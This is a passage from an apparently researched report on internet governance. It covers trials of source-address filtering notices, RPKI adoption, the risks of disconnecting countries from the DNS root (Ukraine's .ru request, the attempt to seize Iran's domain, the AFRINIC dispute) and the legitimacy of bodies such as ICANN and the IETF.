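The link between signing and filtering suggests that some operators are careful in general. If such operators joined MANRS, they would make it look effective even if joining changed nothing. The regression cannot show whether joining has an effect, because only 16 of the 250 providers were members and the model did not include membership.

### The notification trial

A randomised trial avoids this problem because chance decides who receives the advice. *Deployment of Source Address Validation by Network Operators* (Lone, Frik and colleagues, 2022) reports the first such trial on source-address filtering. The researchers identified 2,320 operators whose networks let forged packets out and divided them at random among eight kinds of notification and a control group that received nothing. Outside Brazil, they had to assign notices sent through national bodies or mailing lists to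 whole countries rather than to individual operators.

The researchers emailed some operators privately. For others, they asked the national computer emergency team to pass the message on, or named the networks on a public mailing list for operators. In Brazil, NIC.br, a body that local operators trust, sent notices itself in Portuguese. Some messages added that 75 per cent of operators already filtered. Others said that filtering by other networks was already protecting the recipient, who should "return the favor". The researchers sent the first notices in October 2020 and reminders in December, and tracked the networks until the end of February 2021.

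None of the notifications had a convincing effect. These are the results by type of message, leaving out the mailing lists:

| Message | Operators | Apparently fixed | Risk ratio against control (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 345 | 112 (32.5%) | – |
| Plain notice | 637 | 206 (32.3%) | 0.99 (0.82 to 1.20) |
| Notice with "return the favor" | 539 | 175 (32.5%) | 1.00 (0.82 to 1.22) |
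| Notice saying most operators filter | 472 | 150 (31.8%) | 0.97 (0.80 to 1.19) |

A risk ratio of 1 means a message made no difference. Nearly a third of the control group appeared to fix the problem without hearing from the researchers, so the notices would have looked fairly successful without a control group to compare against. Some of that group had probably upgraded their equipment, and in other cases the faulty device that exposed the problem may have gone offline.

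This casts doubt on earlier evidence that publicity works. Luckie and colleagues had found that fixes doubled, from 10.6 to 21.5 a month, after they began naming networks on operators' mailing lists in April 2018. But they had no control group, and a training programme was running in Brazil at the same time.

In the trial, Brazilian operators named on a public list did slightly better than their control group (p = 0.049). With so many comparisons, one such result could easily be luck, and one of the other groups outside Brazil did worse than its control group with a similar p-value (0.043). Across all countries, the rate of fixing was about 25 per cent higher with public naming, but the plausible range ran from a slight decrease to an increase of about 60 per cent, so the trial leaves open whether publicity works.

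The notices that NIC.br sent to Brazilian operators are the closest the trial came to testing legitimacy, since operators had good reason to take them seriously. The notices had no detectable effect, but they went to only 125 operators, so the trial could easily have missed an improvement of five percentage points. They also repeated advice that was already twenty years old. In a follow-up survey, which only 32 operators answered, 90 per cent said they had known that their network did not filter. The most common reasons for not filtering were a lack of time and not knowing how, so an operator may defer to NIC.br's judgement and still not filter.

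### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

Signing has spread quickly. Internet Society's *Is RPKI ready to ROA?* (2015) reported that signed records covered 6 per cent of the address space in IPv4, the older and still dominant address system. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reported that in early 2026, 60.3 per cent of routes matched a signed record, about six points more than a year earlier, while 37.7 per cent had no record and 2.0 per cent contradicted one. The 2015 figure is a share of addresses and the 2026 figure is a share of routes, so they are not strictly comparable, but the growth is clearly large. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* uses a different count and gives a higher figure for July 2026.

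Fewer networks validate routes than sign them. APNIC put validation at 26.6 per cent worldwide in early 2026, with 61.3 per cent in the North American registry's region and 13.2 per cent in Asia and the Pacific. Some countries in Asia and the Pacific still sign almost all their routes, including Vietnam, which signs 98.5 per cent of its IPv4 routes. A few large carriers can raise protection considerably, because a carrier that drops false routes also protects the smaller networks that connect through it. IPinfo's *RPKI Adoption Is Accelerating* reports that one such carrier, Sparkle, began dropping false routes in February 2026.

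IPv6, the newer address system, shows that solving a coordination problem can also take decades. The IETF designed it in the 1990s because IPv4 would run out of addresses. The two systems are not directly compatible, so a network that adopts IPv6 usually has to run both. The network gains little at first, because nearly everyone is still reachable over IPv4 and it can cope with the shortage by letting many customers share one address. Adoption is still growing. The Japanese provider IIJ counted 99,053 IPv6 routes in September 2025 after merging overlapping ones, 10 per cent more than a year earlier. This count covers the routes networks announce and does not show how many people use them.

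### Testing compliance

MANRS is working on a stricter tier, called MANRS+, for providers that carry other networks' traffic. The tier would check compliance through measurements and audits. Bruder and Müller (2025), in *MANRS+*, designed a test for four of the tier's routing rules. The tester connects to a provider twice, once as a customer and once as a neighbouring network. As the customer, the tester announces a route that the provider should block. If the route reaches the tester's other connection, the provider fails.

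The method worked in a simulated network, but the researchers had not yet tried it on the live internet. They warn that a provider could filter only its connections to the testers, and suggest independent monitoring to catch this. Such monitoring would also address the pattern in the Spoofer results, where members did best on the networks they had probably tested themselves. MANRS+ would still be voluntary, but a reliable certificate could help customers choose a careful provider, giving providers a reason of their own to comply.

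### What explains the differences

Private benefit seems to explain why signing has grown while source-address filtering did not grow in the decade to 2019. It explains less well how common each practice is. A network can also drop incoming packets forged to look as if they came from inside it, which mainly protects the network itself. If self-interest alone decided what networks do, this filtering should be more common than filtering outgoing packets, but Luckie and colleagues found that it was less common.

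| Practice | Who mainly benefits | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Signing route records | The network that signs | 60.3% of routes, early 2026 |
| Validating routes | The network, its customers and the true holders of the addresses | 26.6%, early 2026 |
| Filtering outgoing forged packets | Other networks | At most three-quarters of tested networks, 2019 |
| Filtering incoming forged packets | The network that filters | At most a third of tested networks, 2019 |

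These figures count different things, so only the last two rows are closely comparable. The gap between them may be partly because outgoing forgeries are easier to block. The technical standard for cable internet, for instance, has a built-in way to tie each customer to one address, which blocks outgoing forgeries with little effort from the operator. Campaigns have also concentrated on outgoing packets. Luckie and colleagues argue that equipment makers should switch filtering on by default, which they think is the only likely way to reach the remaining networks.

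Networks do not always follow a recommendation, even when doing so is easy. Gouda, Fontugne and Testart (2025), in *ru-RPKI-ready*, found that holders could sign 47 per cent of the unsigned IPv4 blocks, and 71 per cent of the IPv6 ones, with minimal technical effort. The slides for *ru-RPKI-ready* (2025) show that the largest share of these easy cases was in China and Korea. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that China's coverage then rose from 4 to 81 per cent within months. The cause is unclear, but the state owns China's main carriers, so the increase may not have been voluntary. *ru-RPKI-ready* also calculates that ten organisations could raise worldwide coverage by 7 per cent for IPv4 and 19 per cent for IPv6. A jump in adoption can therefore result from a few decisions and reveal little about how most operators regard the recommendation.

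Evidence about regulation is scarcer because governments have rarely required filtering. Luckie and colleagues heard that the United States nearly made it a condition for selling cloud services to federal agencies, but dropped the idea when companies said it was too hard. Softer official pressure has achieved little. The US National Science Foundation encouraged universities applying for network grants to address filtering, but 3 of 22 winners still let forged packets out in 2019. None of the ten institutions in a comparison group of political science grant winners did. These numbers are too small to prove much, but they don't suggest that the encouragement worked.

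The law may have more effect. Lone and colleagues cite a campaign about websites that broke European privacy law, in which sending letters instead of emails raised the share of sites fixed from 33.9 to 76.3 per cent. They attribute its success partly to the legal consequences of ignoring the problem. But a privacy notice is much easier to correct than a network's filters, so the campaign is only loosely comparable to their own trial.

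### Separating legitimacy from self-interest

None of these studies isolates the effect of legitimacy. If a network signs its routes after MANRS recommends it, the operator may trust MANRS or may just want to protect its own addresses. Outgoing filtering is a better test of legitimacy because it mostly helps others and a network can do it regardless of what other networks do.

A new trial could advise operators to filter both incoming and outgoing traffic, sending the same advice from either a body they trust or one they have never heard of. If the trusted sender increased only incoming filtering, this would suggest that operators trust it about their own interests. If it also increased outgoing filtering, they would be following its advice somewhat against their own interests, which is stronger evidence of legitimacy. The advice should be new, unlike the notices in the 2022 trial, and should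 come with practical help so that a lack of time or skill does not hide the effect.

MANRS could run a similar experiment on membership by admitting qualified applicants in random order and comparing those already admitted with those still waiting. Both groups would have chosen to join, so any difference between them would come from membership.

The sender trial would need about 1,400 operators for each sender to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in filtering from 32 to 37 per cent. The 2022 trial divided only 2,320 operators among nine groups, and it included every operator its researchers could find that had the problem and could be reached by email.

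## Whether coercion damages the connections it governs

Many networks ignore security advice that mainly protects other people, and penalties might get more of them to follow it. But the strongest penalty on the internet is disconnection, and a body that disconnects a member destroys some of the connections it is supposed to look after. Many of the people who run the internet therefore think coercion is self-defeating, even against a country that deserves it.

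### Why everyone uses the same root

Nearly everyone shares one root of the domain name system only because the operators of name servers choose to use it. When someone types example.org, their device normally asks their internet provider's name server. If that server doesn't know where to find .org, it asks one of the root servers, whose addresses come with its software. Twelve independent organisations run the root servers, and they all supply copies of the same file.

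An internet provider could stop querying the root servers at any time. Campbell and Gahnberg (2022), in *Internet Impact Brief*, a study for the Internet Society, point out that an operator can easily keep its own copy of the root zone file. It could then edit that copy or use someone else's version. A small provider that did this would mostly confuse its own customers. If a government ordered every provider in a large country to do it, the same name could lead to different sites in different countries, which engineers call a split root.

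Few operators want to split the network while the root is used only to help computers find each other. If whoever controls the root uses it to coerce other members, those members have a reason to build a substitute for protection. As members move to the substitute, the original network becomes less valuable, and the next threat is weaker because members can leave.

Suppose a network has 100 equal members, which form 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 pairs. If it splits into groups of 70 and 30, it loses the 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs with one member in each group, or 42 per cent of the total. Each member of the smaller group loses 70 of its 99 connections, and each member of the larger group loses 30.

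Suppose each connection is worth 1 a year to a member. A member loses 99 if the 99 others disconnect it, but only 70 if it has prepared a substitute network with 29 who will stay in touch. If its share of the substitute costs 2 a year, preparing one is worthwhile when the member puts its yearly chance of disconnection above 2 in 29, or about 7 per cent. Seeing another member disconnected over a political quarrel might raise a nervous member's estimate from 1 per cent to 10. If the substitute has 50 members, the threshold falls to about 4 per cent, and a disconnected member loses 50 instead of 99.

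The simple count of pairs exaggerates the damage from a split because it gives every pair equal value, even though a school in Peru and a bakery in Finland may never exchange a message. Splits are also rarely complete. A split root affects names, but routers can still carry traffic to numerical addresses, and a company that loses its .ru name may also have a .com name. But the count understates the damage if the smaller group includes a service that everyone needs. The argument also assumes that members gain from each other's presence, which is less true of AI developers than of networks.

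A country can keep a substitute root with exactly the same contents for years without splitting the network. But a country that has one loses less by leaving, so a later quarrel is more likely to end in a split.

### Ukraine's request to remove Russia's domains

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, ICANN received a letter from Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asking it to revoke the Russian suffixes .ru, .рф and .su and to shut down root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg. Silicon UK put the number of domains at stake at five million. Fedorov also asked for help in revoking Russian sites' certificates, which browsers use to check that a site is genuine and to encrypt the connection. OnlineDomain's *Ukraine asks ICANN for sanctions targeting Russia. ICANN refuses!* (2022) reproduces the letter and ICANN's reply. In a separate letter, Fedorov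 asked RIPE NCC, the address registry for Europe and the Middle East, to withdraw its Russian members' addresses.

ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused. He pointed out that independent operators run the root servers, other companies issue the certificates, and global policies do not let ICANN disconnect a country's suffix on its own initiative. He also said that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority", and predicted that acting on one country's request about another's domains would have "devastating and permanent effects" on trust in the system.

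Only the prediction bears on whether coercion does damage, since a community that wanted sanctions could change the policies. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, supported the refusal but disputed ICANN's claim to be neutral. It said ICANN's earlier compliance with American sanctions had prevented registrars from serving people in some countries and made some websites disappear. The common root survived, so it can apparently withstand some political interference without splitting.

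RIPE NCC (2022) also refused, saying it had no mandate and was bound by Dutch law and its community's policies. It expected withdrawing the addresses to have little immediate effect on Russian traffic, because each network decides for itself what to carry. But withdrawal would make the registry less reliable for identifying where traffic comes from, which operators need to know to decide what to block. The Internet Governance Project, a group of internet policy scholars, pointed out that Ukrainian networks could already block Russian ones themselves.

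Campbell and Gahnberg expected worse problems later. Russian networks would probably keep using the addresses they had lost, and if another network also used them, traffic meant for one could reach the other. Operators abroad might also turn off security checks to keep reaching Russian services.

Some engineers and politicians thought that refusing all sanctions was too easy. Groothuis, Woodcock and colleagues (2022), in *Multistakeholder Imposition of Internet Sanctions*, argued that the internet community had a duty to consider sanctions but should aim them at military and propaganda agencies. The three dozen signatories included a serving director of ICANN and its first president. They proposed an open process for publishing lists of addresses and domain names, similar to existing lists of spammers. Each network would then decide whether to block them. Woodcock (2022), in *The role of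 Internet governance in sanctions*, told network operators that the lists would be empty 99 per cent of the time.

Groothuis and colleagues also considered tampering with the signed records that networks use to validate routes, so that those networks would automatically drop the Russian military's routes without affecting neighboring civilian networks. This would have been quick and easy to reverse. But they thought the risk unacceptable, because networks that had joined the scheme for security might leave if it were used for sanctions, which would make the whole internet less secure.

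The proposal did not win general support. Knodel (2022), in *Censorship*, complained that it ignored the effects on more important political forums and clearly lacked consensus. European network engineers had circulated a rival appeal, *Keep the Internet Open*, the day before the proposal came out.

Murphy (2022) reported that individual companies had meanwhile imposed their own sanctions, including the large registrars GoDaddy, Namecheap and IONOS. A smaller registrar, 101domain, stopped taking new customers in Russia and stopped selling .ru names, but it continued to renew existing services. These companies could act without ICANN, and their customers could look for another registrar.

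Groothuis and colleagues supported sanctions but agreed with their opponents about the request to remove .ru. They said removal would mostly hurt civilians, since the Russian military was unlikely to rely on foreign name servers. Russia would probably set up its own root at once and others would follow, leading to an exodus from the common root. ICANN and RIPE NCC might have exaggerated this danger because their position depends on staying neutral. The warning is more credible from people who wanted sanctions, although it remains a prediction.

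### The attempt to seize Iran's domain

American victims of terrorist attacks and their families held unpaid court judgments worth hundreds of millions of dollars against Iran, Syria and North Korea. In June 2014 they tried to make ICANN hand over the three countries' domain suffixes, so they could sell or license the right to run them. A trial court ruled that local law did not let creditors seize suffixes. In *Weinstein v. Islamic Republic of Iran* (Henderson, 2016), the appeal court assumed for the sake of argument that a suffix was property, but still ruled against the families because seizing it would harm third parties.

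The opinion explains how the harm would occur. ICANN could have the root file changed so that requests for .ir went to the families' server. But the records of which sites exist under .ir are on Iran's server, and an American court could not make Iran hand them over. Without these records, people who relied on the root could not reach Iranian sites. Iran would have a powerful incentive to make its internet providers bypass the root and keep using Iran's server. Other governments whose citizens did business with Iranian sites might do the same, and the same name would then lead to different pages in different places.

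Even the families accepted that the root is voluntary. They said in their brief that ICANN had its position only because "the global community allows it to play that role", and that suffix operators could set up a competitor.

The ruling is limited evidence about coercion. The court said only that a breakup was "not beyond imagining", and it did not have to decide how likely one was. It drew on briefs from ICANN, which was defending itself, and from the US government, which still oversaw ICANN. Henderson also cited research finding that an established root has such a large advantage that it will probably split only after serious misconduct. Seizing a country's domain to pay a debt might be serious enough, but a smaller abuse probably would not be.

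### The treaty that divided the ITU

Ukraine and the families failed to get the coercion they wanted, but the ITU did get a new binding treaty at a conference in Dubai in December 2012. The treaty was meant to replace the ITU's 1988 telecommunication regulations. According to ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai*, 151 member states attended and 89 signed on the last day. Khalil (2012) reported that 55 did not sign, some because they wanted to consult their governments first. The United States objected that the treaty could lead to regulation of the internet.

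*Brief on Outcome of the World Conference on International Telecommunications* (2013), by the digital rights group Access Now, reported that the count was still 89 to 55 the following February. It noted that the conference had taken several votes, although the ITU normally works by consensus, and that the proposals most threatening to an open internet had been dropped. Much of the final text was mild. On spam, for instance, states only "should endeavour" to take the necessary measures.

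Some states wanted the treaty to recognise every state's right of access to international telecommunication services, presumably because they feared that sanctions would disconnect them. Others replied that human rights belong to individuals, not states. The conference voted to include the right.

The network did not split when 89 states signed the new treaty and 55 did not. A split along those lines would have disconnected 89 × 55 = 4,895 of the 10,296 pairs of states, or 48 per cent. ITU's *How many countries signed the treaty on the spot in Dubai?* explains that states outside the new treaty remain bound by the 1988 one, which also governs their dealings with states inside the new treaty. The trade publication Fierce Wireless' *Fear and loathing at the WCIT* described two sets of rules emerging but predicted little short-term effect.

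Dubai is therefore evidence that binding rules can divide a body's members, and also that the members' networks can stay connected despite the disagreement. It is weaker evidence about coercion, because nobody punished the 55 states for staying out. Both groups could also fall back on the old treaty, which the ITU had not abolished.

### The fight over Africa's address registry

AFRINIC, the address registry for Africa and the Indian Ocean, did try to use a penalty, and the dispute has lasted more than five years. Starting in 2013, it gave about 6.3 million addresses to Cloud Innovation, a company registered in the Seychelles. *Cloud Innovation Ltd vs AFRINIC (SCR 5C/30/21) Court Update* recounts that in March 2021 the registry accused the company of breaching its contract. Facing the loss of the addresses, the company went to court in Mauritius, where AFRINIC is based. It won a temporary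 order that month, but a judge set the order aside in July, and the company lost its appeal.

The Internet Governance Project's *ICANN fosters some not so smart ideas for AFRINIC* (2025) traces the conflict to a disagreement over whether holders may use African addresses in other regions. The stakes are high because IPv4 addresses are scarce. CircleID's *More Than 80% of AfriNIC Addresses Detected Outside Africa* links Cloud Innovation to 81 per cent of the AFRINIC addresses that measurements found in use outside Africa.

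More lawsuits followed and nearly stopped the registry from working. A court froze its bank accounts for a time, it went years without a functioning board, and a court-appointed receiver took charge. ICANN tried to influence the election of a new board in June 2025. The judge found that ICANN had no standing to bring its application and had not been "acting reasonably and responsibly", according to the Internet Governance Project's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius resolved AFRINIC's governance turmoil* (2025). Members elected a board that September.

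The company had by then asked the court to wind up AFRINIC, arguing that liquidation was the only way to protect the networks that rely on the registry. AFRINIC (2026) reports that the court let ICANN join that case in May 2026. On the same day, the court issued an interim order against Cloud Innovation, whose subsidiary had wrongly told the public that the court had authorised the leasing of AFRINIC's addresses. CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa’s Internet Registry*, citing an unnamed judge, says that the petition should return to court in February 2027.

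Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC disagree about whether the company is a full member of the registry. Nkosi (2026), in *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register*, reports that the company's name appeared on the official register of AFRINIC's members in October, which could give it a say in appointing directors. The company says a court order of June 2025 requires the entry. AFRINIC cites a later oral ruling that the company is "simply a resource member", and wants the entry removed.

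The addresses have apparently kept working, since a registry does not carry traffic. AFRINIC, a party to the dispute, says that the receiver has continued to approve new allocations over the company's objections and that the litigation has cost millions of dollars. Tredger (2026), in *AFRINIC shapes Africa's connectivity blueprint in Cape Town*, reported that AFRINIC's members were discussing address policy in Cape Town in November 2026.

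Cloud Innovation responded to the penalty by suing the registry, not by building a substitute as the argument about the root would predict. People have a reason to sue a registry that can take away valuable property, and whoever wins may be able to control it. The IETF has fewer such opponents because it cannot confiscate anything. But the dispute is also about money and regional policy, and a more tightly drafted contract or a different country's courts might have settled it sooner.

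### Enforcement by peers and browser makers

Networks often punish each other without splitting the internet. In 2018 a researcher publicly documented how the Portuguese company Bitcanal kept announcing other people's internet addresses as its own. Carriers and exchange points, where networks meet to swap traffic, then disconnected it one after another. Mail providers routinely refuse messages from known spammers. Groothuis and colleagues note that essentially all large operators have the equipment to act on blocklists.

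Browser makers have even stronger sanctions. A browser trusts a certificate only if it trusts the company, called a certificate authority, that issued it. In 2011 an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, to create false certificates for Google and other sites, and somebody used them to spy on people in Iran. The main browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks. In 2017 Google announced that its Chrome browser would gradually stop trusting certificates from Symantec, a much larger company that had issued some improperly, and Symantec sold its certificate business.

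Neither decision gave anyone a reason to leave the common network. Site owners had the inconvenience of replacing their certificates, but they could buy new ones from another authority. Authorities that followed the rules had little reason to fear the same treatment.

Google is hardly a peer of the certificate authorities it punishes, because Chrome has such a large share of users that an authority without its trust has almost nothing to sell. Enforcement by a few powerful companies can therefore also avoid fragmentation, at least when most people accept the reason for it.

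The reason for a penalty may matter more than who imposes it. In March 2022, sanctions and the withdrawal of foreign certificate authorities left some Russian sites unable to renew their certificates. Russia responded by creating a state authority. The Russian browser Yandex trusts it but the main Western browsers do not, so some Russian sites work properly only in certain browsers unless users change their settings. The split is small, and no central body ordered the action that led to it.

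| | Penalty for technical abuse | Penalty for politics |
|---|---|---|
| **Central body** | ICANN drops registrars that ignore phishing, and the root stays whole | ICANN and an American court refuse to act against .ru and .ir, so nobody knows |
| **Separate companies** | Carriers drop Bitcanal and browsers drop DigiNotar, with no lasting split | Foreign authorities stop serving some Russian sites, and Russia creates its own authority |

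The pattern fits the insurance example. When ICANN drops a registrar over phishing, an honest registrar's estimate of its own risk hardly changes. A country that sees its neighbour lose service over a war has more reason to worry, because it may one day fall out with the same governments. AFRINIC's case fits less well, since its members disagree about whether using an African address in another region is an abuse.

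A few cases cannot firmly establish the pattern. The categories also overlap, because a government can describe its opponents' websites as a security threat. Voluntary lists like the one Groothuis and colleagues proposed would carry some of the risk of political penalties, though a network that disagreed with a listing could ignore it.

### Russia's and Iran's own reasons to separate

Before Ukraine wrote to ICANN, Russia and Iran were already working towards networks that could run on their own. A 2019 Russian law provided for a national domain name system and required internet providers to install state-controlled equipment. Its sponsors cited an aggressive American cyber strategy, which fits the idea that threats lead countries to take precautions. But the equipment also lets the government block or slow access to websites from within Russia. In 2021 it slowed Twitter after the company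 had not removed posts that the authorities considered illegal.

Iran has spent years building a national network that keeps domestic services running when foreign connections are down. In November 2019, during protests over fuel prices, the government cut most Iranians off from the global internet for about a week. A domestic network means such a shutdown does the government much less harm, because banks and hospitals can stay online.

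Both governments would probably have wanted separable networks even without foreign threats, though those threats may have helped them justify the expense at home. ICANN's refusal to remove .ru did not persuade Russia to give up its plans, so restraint by a central body does not always prevent fragmentation.

### Predictions that nobody has tested

ICANN never removed .ru and the American court never reassigned .ir, so nobody knows whether either act would have split the root, or whether other countries would have followed Russia or Iran out of it. Campbell and Gahnberg's warnings about clashing addresses and abandoned security checks are untested because RIPE NCC left the Russian registrations alone. Their broader claim that politicising the internet's management would "splinter it along geographic and political lines" is also untested.

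This gap is hard to fill because the people in charge are most likely to refuse the kinds of coercion they expect to do the most damage. The penalties they do impose tend to be the safer ones, so a record of harmless penalties against phishing and careless certificate authorities is little evidence of what removing a country would do.

Banking offers a partial test, because there the threat was carried out. Russia began building an alternative to the payment-messaging network SWIFT in 2014, after Western politicians talked of cutting the country off over Crimea. The threat had led Russia to prepare a substitute, as the insurance argument would lead us to expect. In 2022 the EU had SWIFT disconnect several large Russian banks. Few foreign banks had joined the Russian system by then, so disconnection still hurt, and SWIFT remained the main network for international payment messages.

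## What makes recommendations legitimate to those who receive them

A body that has no penalties, or is afraid to use the ones it has, needs people to think they ought to follow its recommendations. Philosophers ask what makes a body deserve legitimacy, and survey researchers ask what leads people to see it as legitimate.

### Grounds for deserving deference

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, described two grounds on which an institution could deserve acceptance. Input legitimacy comes from people's participation, and output legitimacy comes from solving their problems. Vivien Schmidt, another political scientist, later added throughput legitimacy, which depends on the process between participation and results, such as whether officials work openly, competently and accountably. A school canteen has input legitimacy if parents help choose the menu, throughput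 legitimacy if the cook lists the ingredients and answers complaints, and output legitimacy if the children eat well.

Expertise doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because it can improve both how a body works and what it achieves. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) therefore classifies an institution's qualities both by whether they concern procedure or performance and by whether they are democratic, technocratic or fair. For example, holding meetings in public is a democratic procedure, and deciding quickly is a technocratic one.

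In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane reject the older view that an international body is legitimate if states consented to create it. They argue that a dictatorship has no right to rule, so it cannot give an international body that right. The consent of democracies counts for more, but a small democracy has little choice but to join the World Trade Organization, so its consent is not fully voluntary. Its voters also have little influence by the time their government has appointed delegates and the delegates have left most decisions to officials. And a democratic government answers to its own voters, not to the foreigners whom the body's decisions may affect.

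Making the body democratic would answer some of these objections. But Buchanan and Keohane think the conditions for global democracy do not exist, because there is no worldwide public that regularly debates common problems or agrees that it should decide them together.

### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Buchanan and Keohane propose a "Complex Standard" of legitimacy. It presumes that a legitimate body has the continuing consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights, and it adds three tests. The body must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security. It must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and its legitimacy is in doubt if a feasible alternative would do much better. It must also broadly keep to its own procedures and goals. The United Nations programme that let Iraq sell oil to pay for food did badly on the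 last test, as more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks.

A body can fail one test of legitimacy and still be legitimate if it does enough good and the alternatives are bad. Legitimacy is also a less demanding standard than justice, because people disagree about what justice requires, and a world without working institutions would be no more just.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a body passes these tests, so the standard also requires the body to give them the information they need to judge it, in a usable form and at a reasonable cost. Buchanan and Keohane compare a body that withholds this information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car. They also think that outsiders must be able to challenge the terms on which a body is accountable. The World Bank, for example, has long been accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors,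 and this accountability did little for the people its loans affected.

The IETF's openness only partly meets this requirement. Anyone can read its drafts and mailing lists, but someone who wants to know why a working group rejected an objection may have to read hundreds of technical messages. An independent panel ruled against ICANN over .xxx, which counts against ICANN's record of following its own rules, though the case also shows that an outsider with enough money could get a decision reviewed.

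In 1993, the law professor David Caron proposed more specific tests of procedure: whether the people in charge are independent of those they govern, whether they answer for the consequences, whether a court can review their decisions, and whether those affected are represented. Kaye (2019), in *Legitimacy, Collective Authority and Internet Governance*, uses these tests to consider why so many people regard government-led internet governance as illegitimate. Kaye points out that governments have abused the internet, which has convinced many people that they would run it badly. Governments would also struggle to pass the test of independence, since they would be regulating their own surveillance and censorship. But the IETF does not clearly pass it either, because many of its engineers work for companies that sell the products it standardises.

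### Whether advice needs less justification than commands

Buchanan and Keohane write about bodies that make rules and attach consequences to them. They note that philosophers usually take a state's legitimacy to mean that it has the right to force people to comply and that citizens have a duty to obey every rule. They think this is too much to ask of global institutions, which generally do not have coercive power. For them, it is enough that people have moral reasons to follow a body's rules, or at least not to obstruct them, without first approving each one.

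The same reasoning suggests that a body needs even less justification if it only gives advice. If the IETF recommends a badly designed protocol, a network can decline to use it. The IETF owes that network competence and honesty, but perhaps not a vote. Buchanan and Keohane even say that no question of legitimacy arises for a pure coordination rule, such as which side of the road to drive on, as long as nobody cares which side it is.

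But the person who receives advice is not always the person it affects, as credit ratings and lists of spammers show. A doctor who tells an airline that one of its pilots is unfit to fly is only giving advice, but the pilot may lose a career over it and should be able to see the evidence and ask for a second opinion. The justification that advice needs therefore depends on how much the people affected would lose by refusing it, even if it is called a recommendation. The exemption for coordination also disappears when two camps want different standards, as they often do.

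### Confidence in the internet's institutions

The best evidence of what people in internet governance think comes from *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN* (Jongen and Scholte, 2021), which draws on interviews with 529 people between October 2018 and July 2019. Of these, 467 were ICANN insiders: all 30 recent board members, 132 staff, and 305 members of the "community" of companies, engineers, officials and campaigners who help make its policies. The other 62 regularly took part in the IGF but not in ICANN. Each person rated their confidence in the current workings of six institutions from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high).

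| Institution | ICANN insiders | IGF regulars outside ICANN |
|---|---|---|
| IETF | 3.14 | 2.80 |
| Regional address registries | 2.99 | 2.28 |
| ICANN | 2.54 | 2.18 |
| IGF | 2.02 | 2.52 |
| National government | 1.96 | 1.58 |
| ITU | 1.50 | 1.71 |

Jongen and Scholte observe that confidence is generally lower the more states are involved. Coercive power does not explain the ranking nearly as well. The IETF and the ITU's standards arm both issue non-binding recommendations, yet the IETF came first with both groups and the ITU came last or next to last. Insiders also don't seem to have much more confidence in a body merely because it can't coerce them. They had much more confidence in the registries, which can withdraw a network's addresses, than in the IGF, which has no power over anyone.

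Familiarity explains only part of the ranking. The IGF regulars rated the IGF half a point higher than the ICANN insiders did, and rated ICANN lower. Confidence in ICANN was also highest among its own staff (3.11) and board (3.00), and lower in its community (2.45). But even the IGF regulars rated the IETF higher than the IGF. There were only 62 IGF regulars, so each of their averages could easily be off by 0.2.

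Contrary to what Jongen and Scholte had expected, the groups with the most influence at ICANN did not have the most confidence in it. Government officials, whose role there is mainly advisory, gave it an average of 2.58, while the domain name industry gave it 2.45, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Participants from sub-Saharan Africa averaged 2.72 and those from Europe 2.42. Jongen and Scholte suggest that ICANN's spending on outreach to underrepresented regions may have worked. Another possibility is that people from those regions who distrusted ICANN never came to its meetings, or stopped coming.

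A parallel survey partly supports the second explanation. Between October 2017 and August 2019, researchers asked 860 leaders in politics, business, the media, research and civil society about fourteen global institutions. The leaders came from six countries and from international organisations. ICANN averaged 1.70 on a scale from 0 to 3, which put it fifth, just ahead of the World Bank. But leaders in South Africa gave it only 1.29, or 43 per cent of the maximum, while African participants in ICANN had given it 68 per cent of the maximum on their scale. The questions and scales differed, so the comparison is rough.

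Almost half of the leaders (49.7 per cent) gave no opinion of ICANN, which makes some of the country averages hard to interpret. Russian leaders gave ICANN an average of 1.91, almost as high as the American average of 1.93, although the Russian government has long objected to ICANN. However, 56.5 per cent of the Russian leaders gave no opinion, and those who did may have been the ones who worked with ICANN.

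These surveys are better evidence of attitudes within the field than among everyone affected by the internet's institutions. ICANN's insiders had chosen to spend time on it, and 59 per cent of the community members the researchers invited did not give an interview. The scores are also old. The registries' scores predate the lawsuits at AFRINIC, which began in 2021, and ICANN's score predates its refusal to disconnect Russia.

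Confidence is also only a proxy for perceived legitimacy. Someone can be confident that a taxi firm will turn up on time without thinking they should defer to it. Most importantly, the surveys did not measure what people did. An engineer who gives the IETF a 4 may still work for a network that lets out forged packets, even though the IETF has advised against this for more than twenty years.

### What raises confidence in experiments

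Unlike such surveys, an experiment can show why people have confidence in a body, by giving randomly chosen people different descriptions of it. Dellmuth and colleagues did this in late 2016 with about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. A control group rated its confidence in the United Nations and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) from 0 to 10. Six other groups first read a favourable sentence, for example that the UN "holds its meetings about military conflicts in public".

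All six sentences raised confidence. Saying that an institution was good for democracy within countries had the largest effect (0.53 points), followed by efficient decisions (0.46), public meetings (0.43), fairly shared benefits (0.38), effective problem-solving (0.37) and an equal say for members (0.26). The effects are modest, though the largest is about the size of the gap in confidence between the UN Security Council and the IMF. Each came from a single sentence, and people who hear the same thing for years might change their minds more.

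Five of the six sentences had a detectable effect on confidence in the IMF, two on confidence in the UN's work on security, and none on confidence in its work on climate change. This variation suggests that flattery alone does not explain the effects. Because the control group read nothing, any flattering sentence might have raised confidence a little, but it should then have done so in all three cases.

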